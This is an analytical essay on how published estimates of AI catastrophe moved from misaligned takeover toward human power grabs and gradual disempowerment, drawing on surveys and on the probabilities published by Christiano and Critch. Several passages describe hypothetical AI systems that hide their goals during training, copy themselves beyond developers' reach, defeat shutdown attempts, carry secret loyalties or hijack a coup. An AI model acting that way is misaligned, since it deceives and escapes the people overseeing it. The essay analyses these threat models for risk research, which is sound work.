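# How estimates of AI risk shifted toward power concentration and gradual disempowerment after 2023

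## What an estimate of AI catastrophe counts, and how it is divided

Researchers have argued for about two decades that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover, and many of them estimate its probability. These estimates, nicknamed p(doom), are subjective probabilities, based on judgement because there are no past cases to count. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew wide public attention to the practice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had just discovered it. A companion article, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected some of the estimates: around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 99.99% from the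 AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such estimates wild guesses. They may also refer to different outcomes, since some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Until about 2023, most published estimates centred on AI systems that escape human control and seize power for themselves. From 2024 to 2026, a growing body of writing gave more weight to rule by a small elite, people using AI to seize power, and a slow loss of human influence that nobody intends. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow scenarios, treats them as a new class and contrasts them with the sudden takeovers in what it calls "conventional accounts", which include books and papers from 2008 to 2023. The shift may reflect a changed view of the danger or only a different way of adding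 it up, depending on what each estimate counts.

### The outcomes in dispute

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an AI is misaligned if it does not reliably pursue the goals its users or makers want. (80,000 Hours advises people on which global problems to work on.) *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to whole societies, calling an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned in the first sense, even though the state it supports is badly misaligned in the second.

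A misaligned takeover happens when AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. For example, a system might behave well throughout testing, copy itself beyond its developer's reach, defeat every attempt to shut it down, and from then on decide what happens to people.

In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of a country or the world. The best-known version is the AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI replaces the human supporters a coup once needed. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. It describes a scenario in which a project leader orders combat robots to surround the White House, and generals find that the robots no longer obey them. The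 robots have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

Power concentration is the broader class, covering every outcome in which a few people hold largely unchecked power, whether they got there by a coup or by slower economic and political means. Power here means an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist, a definition that *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* adapts from Max Weber. An oligarchic outcome is one in which a small elite reaches that position through ownership and influence, without a coup. An 80,000 Hours interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi with the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes one in which elections continue, voters grow richer and choose whoever offers the nicest handouts, and a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

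Estimates of the risk of AI-enabled power concentration depend on how few people must hold power and what they must control. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some researchers worry mainly about one ruler or a very small group, while others include hundreds or even thousands of people with unchecked power. In her profile, the extreme case requires more than seizing one government, because no single institution today, even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions about the future. A question about a coup in one country will therefore get a higher number than a question about a ruler of the world, even from a respondent with stable views.

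In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any seizure of power. People might still vote and shop, and might be richer than ever, but AI systems would do the work, generate the tax revenue and draft the laws, so very little would depend on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure food, land or basic freedom. An estimate that includes only absolute disempowerment could be far smaller than one that includes both.

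### Existential catastrophe, extinction and a bad future

Most serious estimates use a term from philosophy instead of "doom". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or could drastically and permanently destroy its chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true.

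Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes, defined relative to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum attainable. Humanity may die out before reaching it, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" (flawed realization), or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. A permanent dictatorship with mature technology, or a civilisation of machines that has no use for people, could fall under flawed realization even if everyone were alive and well fed.

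Ord's *The precipice* (2020) gives a shorter list: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form". A dystopia counts only if it is locked in, meaning practically impossible to reverse. A dictatorship that falls after forty years is horrific, but it leaves the long-term future open. Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them. As an EA Forum encyclopedia entry summarises it, some of the people living under an enforced dystopia want it, none want an undesired one, and most want a desired one. Lasting rule by an AI-equipped dictator is clearly the enforced kind. Gradual disempowerment looks like the undesired kind, though the contented voters in Hadshar's oligarchy could be living in a desired one.

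The formal concept of existential risk included tyranny well before 2024. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry for AI safety researchers, gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples. But Bostrom complained in 2012 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt exclusively with extinction.

The wide concept also has a drawback in that it is partly evaluative, as Bostrom concedes. Extinction is a matter of fact, but classifying a future as dismally flawed requires a view about what makes a future good. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys rival definitions, including some based on loss of potential and others on loss of expected value. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every physical and political event of the next century and still give different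 probabilities of existential catastrophe.

Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a bad future are three different events, and each needs its own estimate. Extinction entails disempowerment, but people could lose all control over their future and still survive. Permanent disempowerment also differs from existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, and that Ord did not mean to exclude the value of our successors. If AI systems displaced humans and then built a civilisation of great value, humans would be disempowered, but there might be no existential catastrophe by Bostrom's wording. An existential catastrophe could also happen without disempowerment, if humans stayed in control but wasted nearly all of their prospects.

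Estimates of p(doom) and of existential catastrophe can differ widely. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of AI systems that leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the reachable universe, some four billion galaxies, for themselves. Many people would not call that doom, but the essay argues that it fits Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe because humanity has lost almost everything it might have become. Someone could therefore hold a p(doom) of 20% and a probability of existential catastrophe of 90% to 98% without contradiction. Some readers objected that calling the loss of distant galaxies "existential" misuses the English word, and one of them uses the term only for losses of more than about 99.999% of humanity's potential. I don't consider either side's vocabulary settled, but the choice of threshold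 alone can change an estimate by tens of percentage points.

People often debate p(doom) without noticing that they define it differently. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, another LessWrong essay, lists other possible meanings, including death within ten years or within two hundred, death given that human-level AI arrives, and death given superintelligence. A commenter there imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think permanent disempowerment is very likely. Alice says 90% because she means disempowerment, while Bob says 5% because he means extinction, so Alice wrongly concludes that Bob is optimistic about human control. A small poll suggests that Bob's usage is common. Of the 21 people who answered a question about the definition in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. Answers from so few volunteers on one forum don't establish what the public or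 even researchers mean, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume "doom" includes disempowerment.

### Probabilities, shares and conditions

After estimating the total risk, a forecaster divides it among causes. A cause's probability is the chance that it brings about a catastrophe. Its risk share is the proportion of the total assigned to it, which can change even if the cause's probability does not.

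In an invented example where the causes do not overlap, a forecaster gives misaligned takeover a 20% chance and human takeover 5%, so human takeover makes up a fifth of her total. If good news about alignment leads her to cut misaligned takeover to 10%, human takeover rises to a third of the total, although she thinks it as likely as before. If she instead keeps her original figures and starts counting gradual disempowerment, which she has always thought 10% likely, her total rises from 25% to 35% and the share of misaligned takeover falls from 80% to 57%, although her expectations have not changed.

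The attention a problem gets is a poor guide to either quantity. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how neglected and solvable they are as well as by their scale, so a problem can rank higher because few people work on it. It knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration.

Many published figures are also conditional estimates: they assume that something else has happened. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenarios, reported its members' guesses in October 2025 for the chance that an AI company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The guesses ran from 2% to 20%, "conditional on avoiding AI takeover". Those numbers describe only the futures in which no AI takeover occurs, and a reader cannot set them beside an unconditional estimate until they have been scaled down. The rule for doing so is short:

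P(human takeover) = P(no misaligned takeover) × P(human takeover given no misaligned takeover)

The overall chance of a human takeover equals the chance that misaligned AI does not take over, multiplied by the chance that humans take over if it does not. This rule counts a future as a human takeover only if misaligned AI does not also take over in it. Without that convention, the chance that both takeovers happen must be added to the product.

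If a forecaster becomes more optimistic about alignment, and so more confident that AI will not seize power, her estimate of the probability of human takeover therefore rises too, unless she lowers the probability that people seize power if AI does not. The increase comes from multiplying the two probabilities, so it does not require new evidence about the ambitions of presidents or chief executives.

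Progress on alignment may also raise the second factor, the conditional probability. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong research map with the same title as the 80,000 Hours profile, starts from a world in which the alignment problem is solved and AI reliably does what its operators want, which is what a usurper needs. 80,000 Hours adds that if people suspect AI is misaligned, a would-be ruler may hold back for fear that it will turn on him. Neither source measures the size of this effect.

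### Where the causes run together

Dividing an estimate by type of catastrophe assumes that an observer could tell which type had occurred. That is doubtful, partly because some labels describe a result and others describe how it comes about. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of humans who seize power with AI disempower everyone else. Disempowerment in that sense is the result of a coup, while "gradual disempowerment" refers to a particular way of becoming disempowered.

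A coup could also lead to a takeover by misaligned AI. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that presented the Forethought report, one participant reasons that a plotter must trust AI systems to seize power for him and cannot easily use people to check on them, since most people would oppose the plot. If the systems have goals of their own, they could use the coup to take power for themselves. They might leave him in office for a while because a human figurehead is useful in international politics. He would believe that he ruled, but the AI systems would be certain to end up in control. The participants did not agree on a label for that case, and a forecaster has to pick one before dividing the total.

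Slow change can also end in a seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that no longer need their citizens' taxes, or human police and soldiers who might refuse an order. One person, or one AI system, trying to seize power would meet the least resistance under those conditions. Hadshar observes that the same process may look like the gradual erosion of checks and balances at an early stage and like a power grab at a late one. A forecaster may therefore classify it as a coup or as gradual disempowerment, depending on which stage she treats as the cause.

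Some researchers conclude that the distinction between human and AI takeover is not worth making. Hadshar reports two of their reasons: most takeovers would involve both kinds of power-seeking, and most of the future's value would be lost whichever side won. Their objection is stronger for estimating the total risk than for deciding what to do about it, because a safeguard that keeps AI obedient to its operators does not stop an operator who wants to be a dictator.

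A forecaster who assigns human takeover, oligarchy and gradual disempowerment a larger share of her total estimate in 2026 than in 2021 may have changed her mind about how AI systems, governments and companies will behave. Or she may have the same expectations as before but now count outcomes that she used to leave out.

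## 2019 to early 2024: how researchers divided the risk before the shift

In the late 2010s, the best-known story of AI catastrophe came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As most readers remember it, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than its makers and takes over the world because its goals are hostile to humanity. Some researchers doubted that disaster would happen this way, and from 2019 they described alternatives. A few also estimated how much of the risk each one accounted for. Those estimates are the baseline for measuring any later rise in the share assigned to human takeover or gradual disempowerment.

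### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways AI could go wrong, one slow and one sudden. Both follow if developers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He argued that failure would probably not come as a surprise attack by one malicious system.

The slow failure starts because measurable goals are easier to pursue than those that are hard to measure. A political campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win a person's vote, but not whether its candidate would help create the society that person wants, because that can't be tested quickly. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, since it lets organisations search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that score best. Police forces would use it to reduce reported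 crime, and companies to raise profits. People would get richer for a while, but eventually the police systems would keep complaints down by suppressing them, and the companies would make their money by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

People would notice some of this and correct the measures, until the system became too complicated for them to follow. They would then automate the corrections too, using systems that were also optimized for something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In what Christiano called "going out with a whimper", humans would lose the ability to steer their society, possibly without ever agreeing that anything had gone wrong.

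The sudden failure, "going out with a bang", arises because developers train AI systems by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends also has a reason to perform well, because good performance gets it deployed, so developers can't easily tell it from a system that shares their aims. Christiano thought it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, since influence is useful for many goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He found some reassurance in the fact that developers change systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to deceive anyone.

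If influence-seekers did survive training, they would spread through the economy by being helpful, until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

Christiano's whimper scenario closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues later called gradual disempowerment, although Christiano traced it to a failure of alignment. People disagreed from the start about whether it also counts as a takeover. A Vox article took it to mean that humans would become irrelevant without dying out. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking the scenario involved no robot armies. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems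 in conflict with people would command forces that people could not defeat.

There is also reason to doubt that the whimper is a separate danger. To hide its failures from surveys and journalists, a police system would have to plan far ahead and anticipate human opposition. Developers could probably teach a system that capable to pursue a vague goal such as preventing crime. If it hid its failures anyway, the problem would look like ordinary misalignment. A sceptic can add that governments would presumably step in, since they already regulate banks and hospitals heavily to prevent much smaller harms. Christiano doubted this on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no alternative to the system, which is powerful enough to stop them from undoing it.

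One reader replied with a list of dangers that even this broader picture left out, including AI-driven propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and societies that fix their values permanently before they have worked out what they want. Christiano answered that several of these were different problems and that he had only tried to describe a failure of intent alignment.

### The survey of August 2020

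For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in August 2020, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 responded. They asked each respondent to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of five scenarios and a catch-all for everything else. The answers therefore measure each scenario's share of the risk, regardless of how likely the respondent thought a catastrophe was.

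| Scenario | What it covers | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Christiano's bang | Many influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence | 16% |
| Christiano's whimper | AIs pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence | 18% |
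| War and misuse | Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have happened without AI, or deliberately misuse AI outside such a war | 26% for the two together |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The medians were even closer together, at between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%, so the means are the better guide to shares. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future.

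Half is a fair summary of the group's answers, but few respondents gave answers close to it. For every scenario, at least one person gave a share of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as confident as one is in the odds of a fair die).

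The whimper scenario makes the 2020 results harder to compare with later estimates, because a forecaster in 2026 might well call it gradual disempowerment. That would move 18% of the 2020 total to gradual disempowerment and leave 32% for misaligned takeover. The 2020 definition required only a permanent loss of "some influence", which many later writers would not accept as a catastrophe. On the other hand, a few respondents who chose "other" described variants of the three misalignment scenarios, so the total share for misaligned AI, including the whimper, was probably a little above half.

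The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the Superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that this did not necessarily mean respondents found the scenario itself less plausible, because they may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and people tend to assign a smaller share of the risk to the oldest scenario as they learn of new ones.

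Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that the same respondents gave a median estimate of about 10% for an AI catastrophe, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. If misaligned AI accounted for half of that risk, it contributed very roughly five percentage points, and everything else contributed another five. Alexander also noticed that people in government and policy work worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about alignment failures. The difference was on the order of 15% versus 10%. A later survey that recruited more policy researchers could therefore show a shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

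All of this rests on little data. As late as May 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI, knew of only two surveys of AI safety and governance specialists (*AI Risk Surveys*, 2023). The 2020 survey's questions were also ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues meant to include any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, such as a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one, but one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

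### Worries about an AI dictator

The 2020 survey had no separate category for human takeover or oligarchy. Both belonged under misuse, if respondents thought of them at all. Astral Codex Ten illustrated misuse with three kinds of example: terrorists who use AI to invent superweapons, a dictatorship that uses it to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become "a permanent feudal oligarchy". The published figures do not separate these cases, so they do not show how much of the 26% for war and misuse belonged to what later writers call power concentration.

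Some of the people building AI had taken the danger of a dictator seriously for years. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk wrote in a 2016 email that it would be "really bad news" if the rival lab DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

A year later, Musk's colleagues made the same argument about him. OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it and hold most of the shares. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on 20 September 2017, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the better-than-human AI they hoped to build. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and said they feared it too. They therefore thought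 it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", in a passage that readers quoted under *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also had doubts about Sam Altman's motives. Musk called the email the final straw, and he left the board early in 2018.

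OpenAI (2024) said in its own timeline that it refused Musk's terms because control by one person would have been contrary to its mission. The company was fighting Musk in court at the time and had an obvious interest in that account. But the emails themselves date from 2017, and they describe a specific kind of human takeover, in which an owner gains sole command of a powerful AI system through a company's share structure, without a coup. They contain no probabilities, and they became public only in 2024, through a lawsuit, so they did not directly influence estimates made in the years between.

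### Failure without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) wrote stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI system is the cause. They differ from scenarios in which a dictator or a misaligned system is to blame.

In his main story, the "Production Web", software firms sell an assistant that at first helps managers and soon does their jobs. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as mining, construction and utilities, start to trade mainly with each other, because dealing with humans slows them down. Workers retire on generous terms and goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can prove harm in court, because the legal test is harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Eventually the companies get everything they need from each other.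 They no longer have to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

Critch then changed the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of falling behind, but the ending stays the same. He concluded that competitive pressure to produce was the cause, and called such a pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues whichever actor performs each step. For example, if someone distracts one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. Similarly, a competitor would replace any one AI system that was aligned or shut down, so people would have to weaken the competition to stop the Production Web.

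One commenter doubted that competition alone could cause the harm, arguing that a company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders can automate just as fast, join the same network of trades and still spend its profits on what the shareholders want. Critch's story doesn't settle the question, because his companies also acquire objectives that nobody chose, so misalignment is part of the cause. His shorter "Flash War" is a clearer example of a catastrophe without misaligned objectives. Two countries build AI systems to detect an attack and retaliate automatically, one system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone, although neither country wanted it and the faulty system had no aims of its own.

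Critch did not present the idea as new. He credited Scott Alexander, who in 2016 had described an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans, and researchers who had written about AI companies lowering their safety standards to win a race. But two years later Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, could still observe that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks concentrated on a single misaligned system. (Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who had himself used the model of one human and one machine.)

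"TASRA," a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, sorts the risks by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions. If no unified group created the technology, the paper attributes the harm to diffusion of responsibility. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. If a unified group created the technology, its members may have underestimated the impact, expected a large impact but no serious danger, or foreseen the harm and gone ahead anyway. If they intended harm, the paper classes the case as criminal or state weaponization, depending on whether they acted for a government.

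These categories don't correspond to those of the 2020 survey. A misaligned takeover could follow from an honest mistake or from a company's indifference to a danger it knew about, and these causes belong in different categories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that Critch and Russell did not classify catastrophes by how many people take part in causing them, which is what distinguishes a coup from a failure of society as a whole. Their scheme is useful for finding neglected dangers, but it doesn't rank them by probability. Critch published a numerical split in 2024.

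### Christiano's numbers of April 2023

In April 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for outcomes that people tend to combine under p(doom). He put the probability of AI takeover at 22%, meaning that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to make them share human values or care much about helping. The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for the case where those systems don't take over but build smarter successors that later do.

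He separately estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of this, so he expected most people to survive in about half of all takeovers. The other 9 points came from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He gave another 15% to other irreversible mistakes during a period of very fast change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

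His estimates add up to a 46% chance (22% + 9% + 15%) that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of powerful AI. The 22% already includes the 11% for deaths in a takeover. Takeover made up 48% of the total, very close to the share that the 2020 respondents had given to misaligned AI. His numbers also imply that if AI does not take over, which he thought 78% likely, the chance of ruin by other means is about 31% (24 in 78).

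Christiano asked readers not to rely on these numbers. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was related to his day job. He also wouldn't have described deaths from later wars as deaths "from AI". His total reached 46% partly because he counted everything that might go irreversibly wrong in those ten years, whatever the cause.

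Human takeover has no separate estimate here either. It presumably falls within the 15%, as a form of permanent dystopia, but only if the regime is locked in.

One commenter who tried the exercise under his post gave 24% to takeover and 31% to doom overall, so takeover made up about three-quarters of the danger rather than half. The commenter thought the world was "really robust" and doubted that it would go off course unless something actively pushed it. The commenter also left a 33% chance that events would fit none of the categories.

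### What the public debate and the interviews recorded

News readers saw little of this variety. In January 2024 newspapers reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure came from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised as possibly biased towards alarm. The survey also asked half of its respondents about AI empowering authoritarian rulers, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists this among "everyday risks", with misinformation and inequality, separately from the questions on extinction. Specialists also narrowed the question, sometimes openly. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, analysed AI systems that seek power for themselves and noted that this was not the only version of the worry. He did not estimate the other dangers, so his analysis does not show that they are small.

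Takeover was still the most common account of the risk among the 17 AI safety researchers McLean (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted it to some degree and two argued against it. McLean counted only the views that people raised themselves, so the other eight did not necessarily disagree. The count probably understates support for the takeover account, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, and its researchers had been warning of misaligned takeover for longer than almost anyone.

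The dissenters gave reasons that later became more familiar. Alex Turner argued that the takeover story rests on assumptions that no longer hold, because language models usually grasp what people mean from a few words instead of misreading every request by taking it literally. He still considered a takeover possible, but only because some human would ask for it. Nora Belrose put the probability of misaligned takeover at around 1% and of locked-in extreme inequality at around 5%. She reasoned that most people can earn a living today because the economy needs their labour, which limits how poor they can become. If AI does every job better, that limit disappears, and whether the poor share in the new wealth depends on politics. Belrose was one of the first to estimate the probability of power concentration and rank it above takeover.

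Other interviewees described slower declines. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems which don't follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks and courts, much as a rumour starts a bank run, and that the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined an AI economy in which there was no longer any reason to let humans run things, and they were confined to a kind of wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur.

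McLean had asked for the most likely way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so a researcher with Christiano's numbers would answer "AI takeover" while placing slightly more than half of the risk elsewhere. This is how takeover could dominate interviews and headlines for years even though the more careful estimates already attributed about half of the risk to other causes. A forecaster who assigns half of her total to those causes in 2026 therefore matches the 2020 average. She may divide that half differently, however, because in 2020 much of it was assigned to war, misuse and scenarios that hardly anyone had written up.

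## 2024 to 2026: the case that humans could lose influence without a takeover

In 2020, a survey respondent who expected a slow catastrophe had to choose between Christiano's "whimper" scenario and "other". From 2024, researchers described in more detail how humanity could lose its future without any AI system seizing power. They agree that ordinary competition could cause much of the damage, but they expect different outcomes, from a sudden collapse to a comfortable life in which people no longer decide anything important.

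### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasted two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust over time, until a shock causes a permanent collapse that a healthier society would have avoided. Climate change similarly results from many greenhouse gas emissions that are each negligible.

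The smaller disruptions are harms that researchers usually classify as ethical or social, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses. People who worry about extinction often treat these as a separate subject. Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake because these harms could be the early stages of a catastrophe.

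Her illustration takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of growing distrust make it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

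Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, which her definition requires. She also leaves open how fragile a society must become before it reaches the critical threshold, and recommends simulations to study this. She describes where risk could arise but doesn't estimate its probability.

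Her scenario also differs somewhat from gradual disempowerment, because it ends in blackouts and war. People could become disempowered even in a society that stays rich and orderly.

### Critch's 35% and 50%

In 2024 Andrew Critch, who had described the Production Web scenario three years earlier, published separate probabilities for sudden and slow human extinction. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that humanity would get through that stage but die out after gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI. That left a 15% chance of survival.

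Critch expected both processes to be fast by historical standards. Of the 35%, he assigned 28 percentage points to a loss of control before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. Of the 50%, he assigned 40 points to a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

He called the slower process "industrial dehumanization". As in the Production Web, automated industries learn to supply each other without people, who then die from pollution, resource depletion or war. In 2024 he added a motive, predicting that 1% to 10% of humanity would knowingly tolerate this. He named their attitude "successionism" because it accepts machines as humanity's successors. These people would gain power from the process until it killed them too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, he thought that more than 1% of developers, perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human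 extinction for the sake of other goals. This is a personal impression, not a survey result, but it explains why he doesn't think obedient AI would be enough, since its owner may not mind if humanity ends.

Some futures fit both of Critch's descriptions. If AI escapes human control and automated industry then kills everyone, he counts the case under the 35%, because people had already lost the ability to prevent what followed. The 50% covers only extinctions without an early loss of control, so he can add the two numbers. Critch must therefore have thought that if humanity avoided the first kind of extinction, which he gave a 65% chance, the second was about 77% likely (50 in 65).

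In 2023, Critch already considered extinction through the interactions of many AI systems more likely than sudden takeover by one, so the 59% of his total that comes from industrial dehumanization doesn't show a shift in his view. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) gave the first route about 50%, and placed it some years after people had built AGI that was individually "safe" in the sense of obeying its creators and users. It gave 15–25% to extinction by an out-of-control "singleton", a single AI that dominates the world. Critch had raised that estimate from 10–15% because he considered Microsoft's recent behaviour in releasing AI models reckless.

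| Critch's estimate | May 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of an early AGI | 15% to 25% | 35% |
| Extinction through a gradual handover | About 50% | 50% |
| Gradual handover as a share of the two | 67% to 77% | 59% |

Critch's estimate of the probability of a gradual handover therefore stayed the same, while its share of the total risk fell. The comparison is rough, because a singleton is a narrower idea than losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and the two sets of estimates cover different periods. Still, he did not become more worried about a gradual handover after 2023, and any shift in his views was towards the traditional worry about losing control of AI.

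One reader doubted that humanity would last long enough for industrial dehumanization to kill anyone, because technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably also let somebody destroy humanity quickly, on purpose or by accident. Critch agreed that a loss of control was the likelier cause of any extinction completed within a decade, but said that his slower route extended to 2050. This explains the dates but not why humanity would avoid all the faster catastrophes in the meantime. A forecaster who isn't convinced that humanity would avoid them should give the slow route much less than 50%.

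### Why institutions might stop serving people

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that humans could lose influence even without a final crash or people who welcome extinction. They began by asking why governments and markets serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

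If AI does the work instead, institutions lose a reason to look after people. The deliberate controls also weaken, since a strike has no effect when nobody needs the workers. AI systems would also be better than humans at exploiting existing harmful incentives. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that institutions could drift further from what people want, until people could no longer command resources or influence events.

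Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy coffee because she earns a wage, and she earns a wage because others need her work. If AI takes over that work, workers will no longer receive most of the money, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

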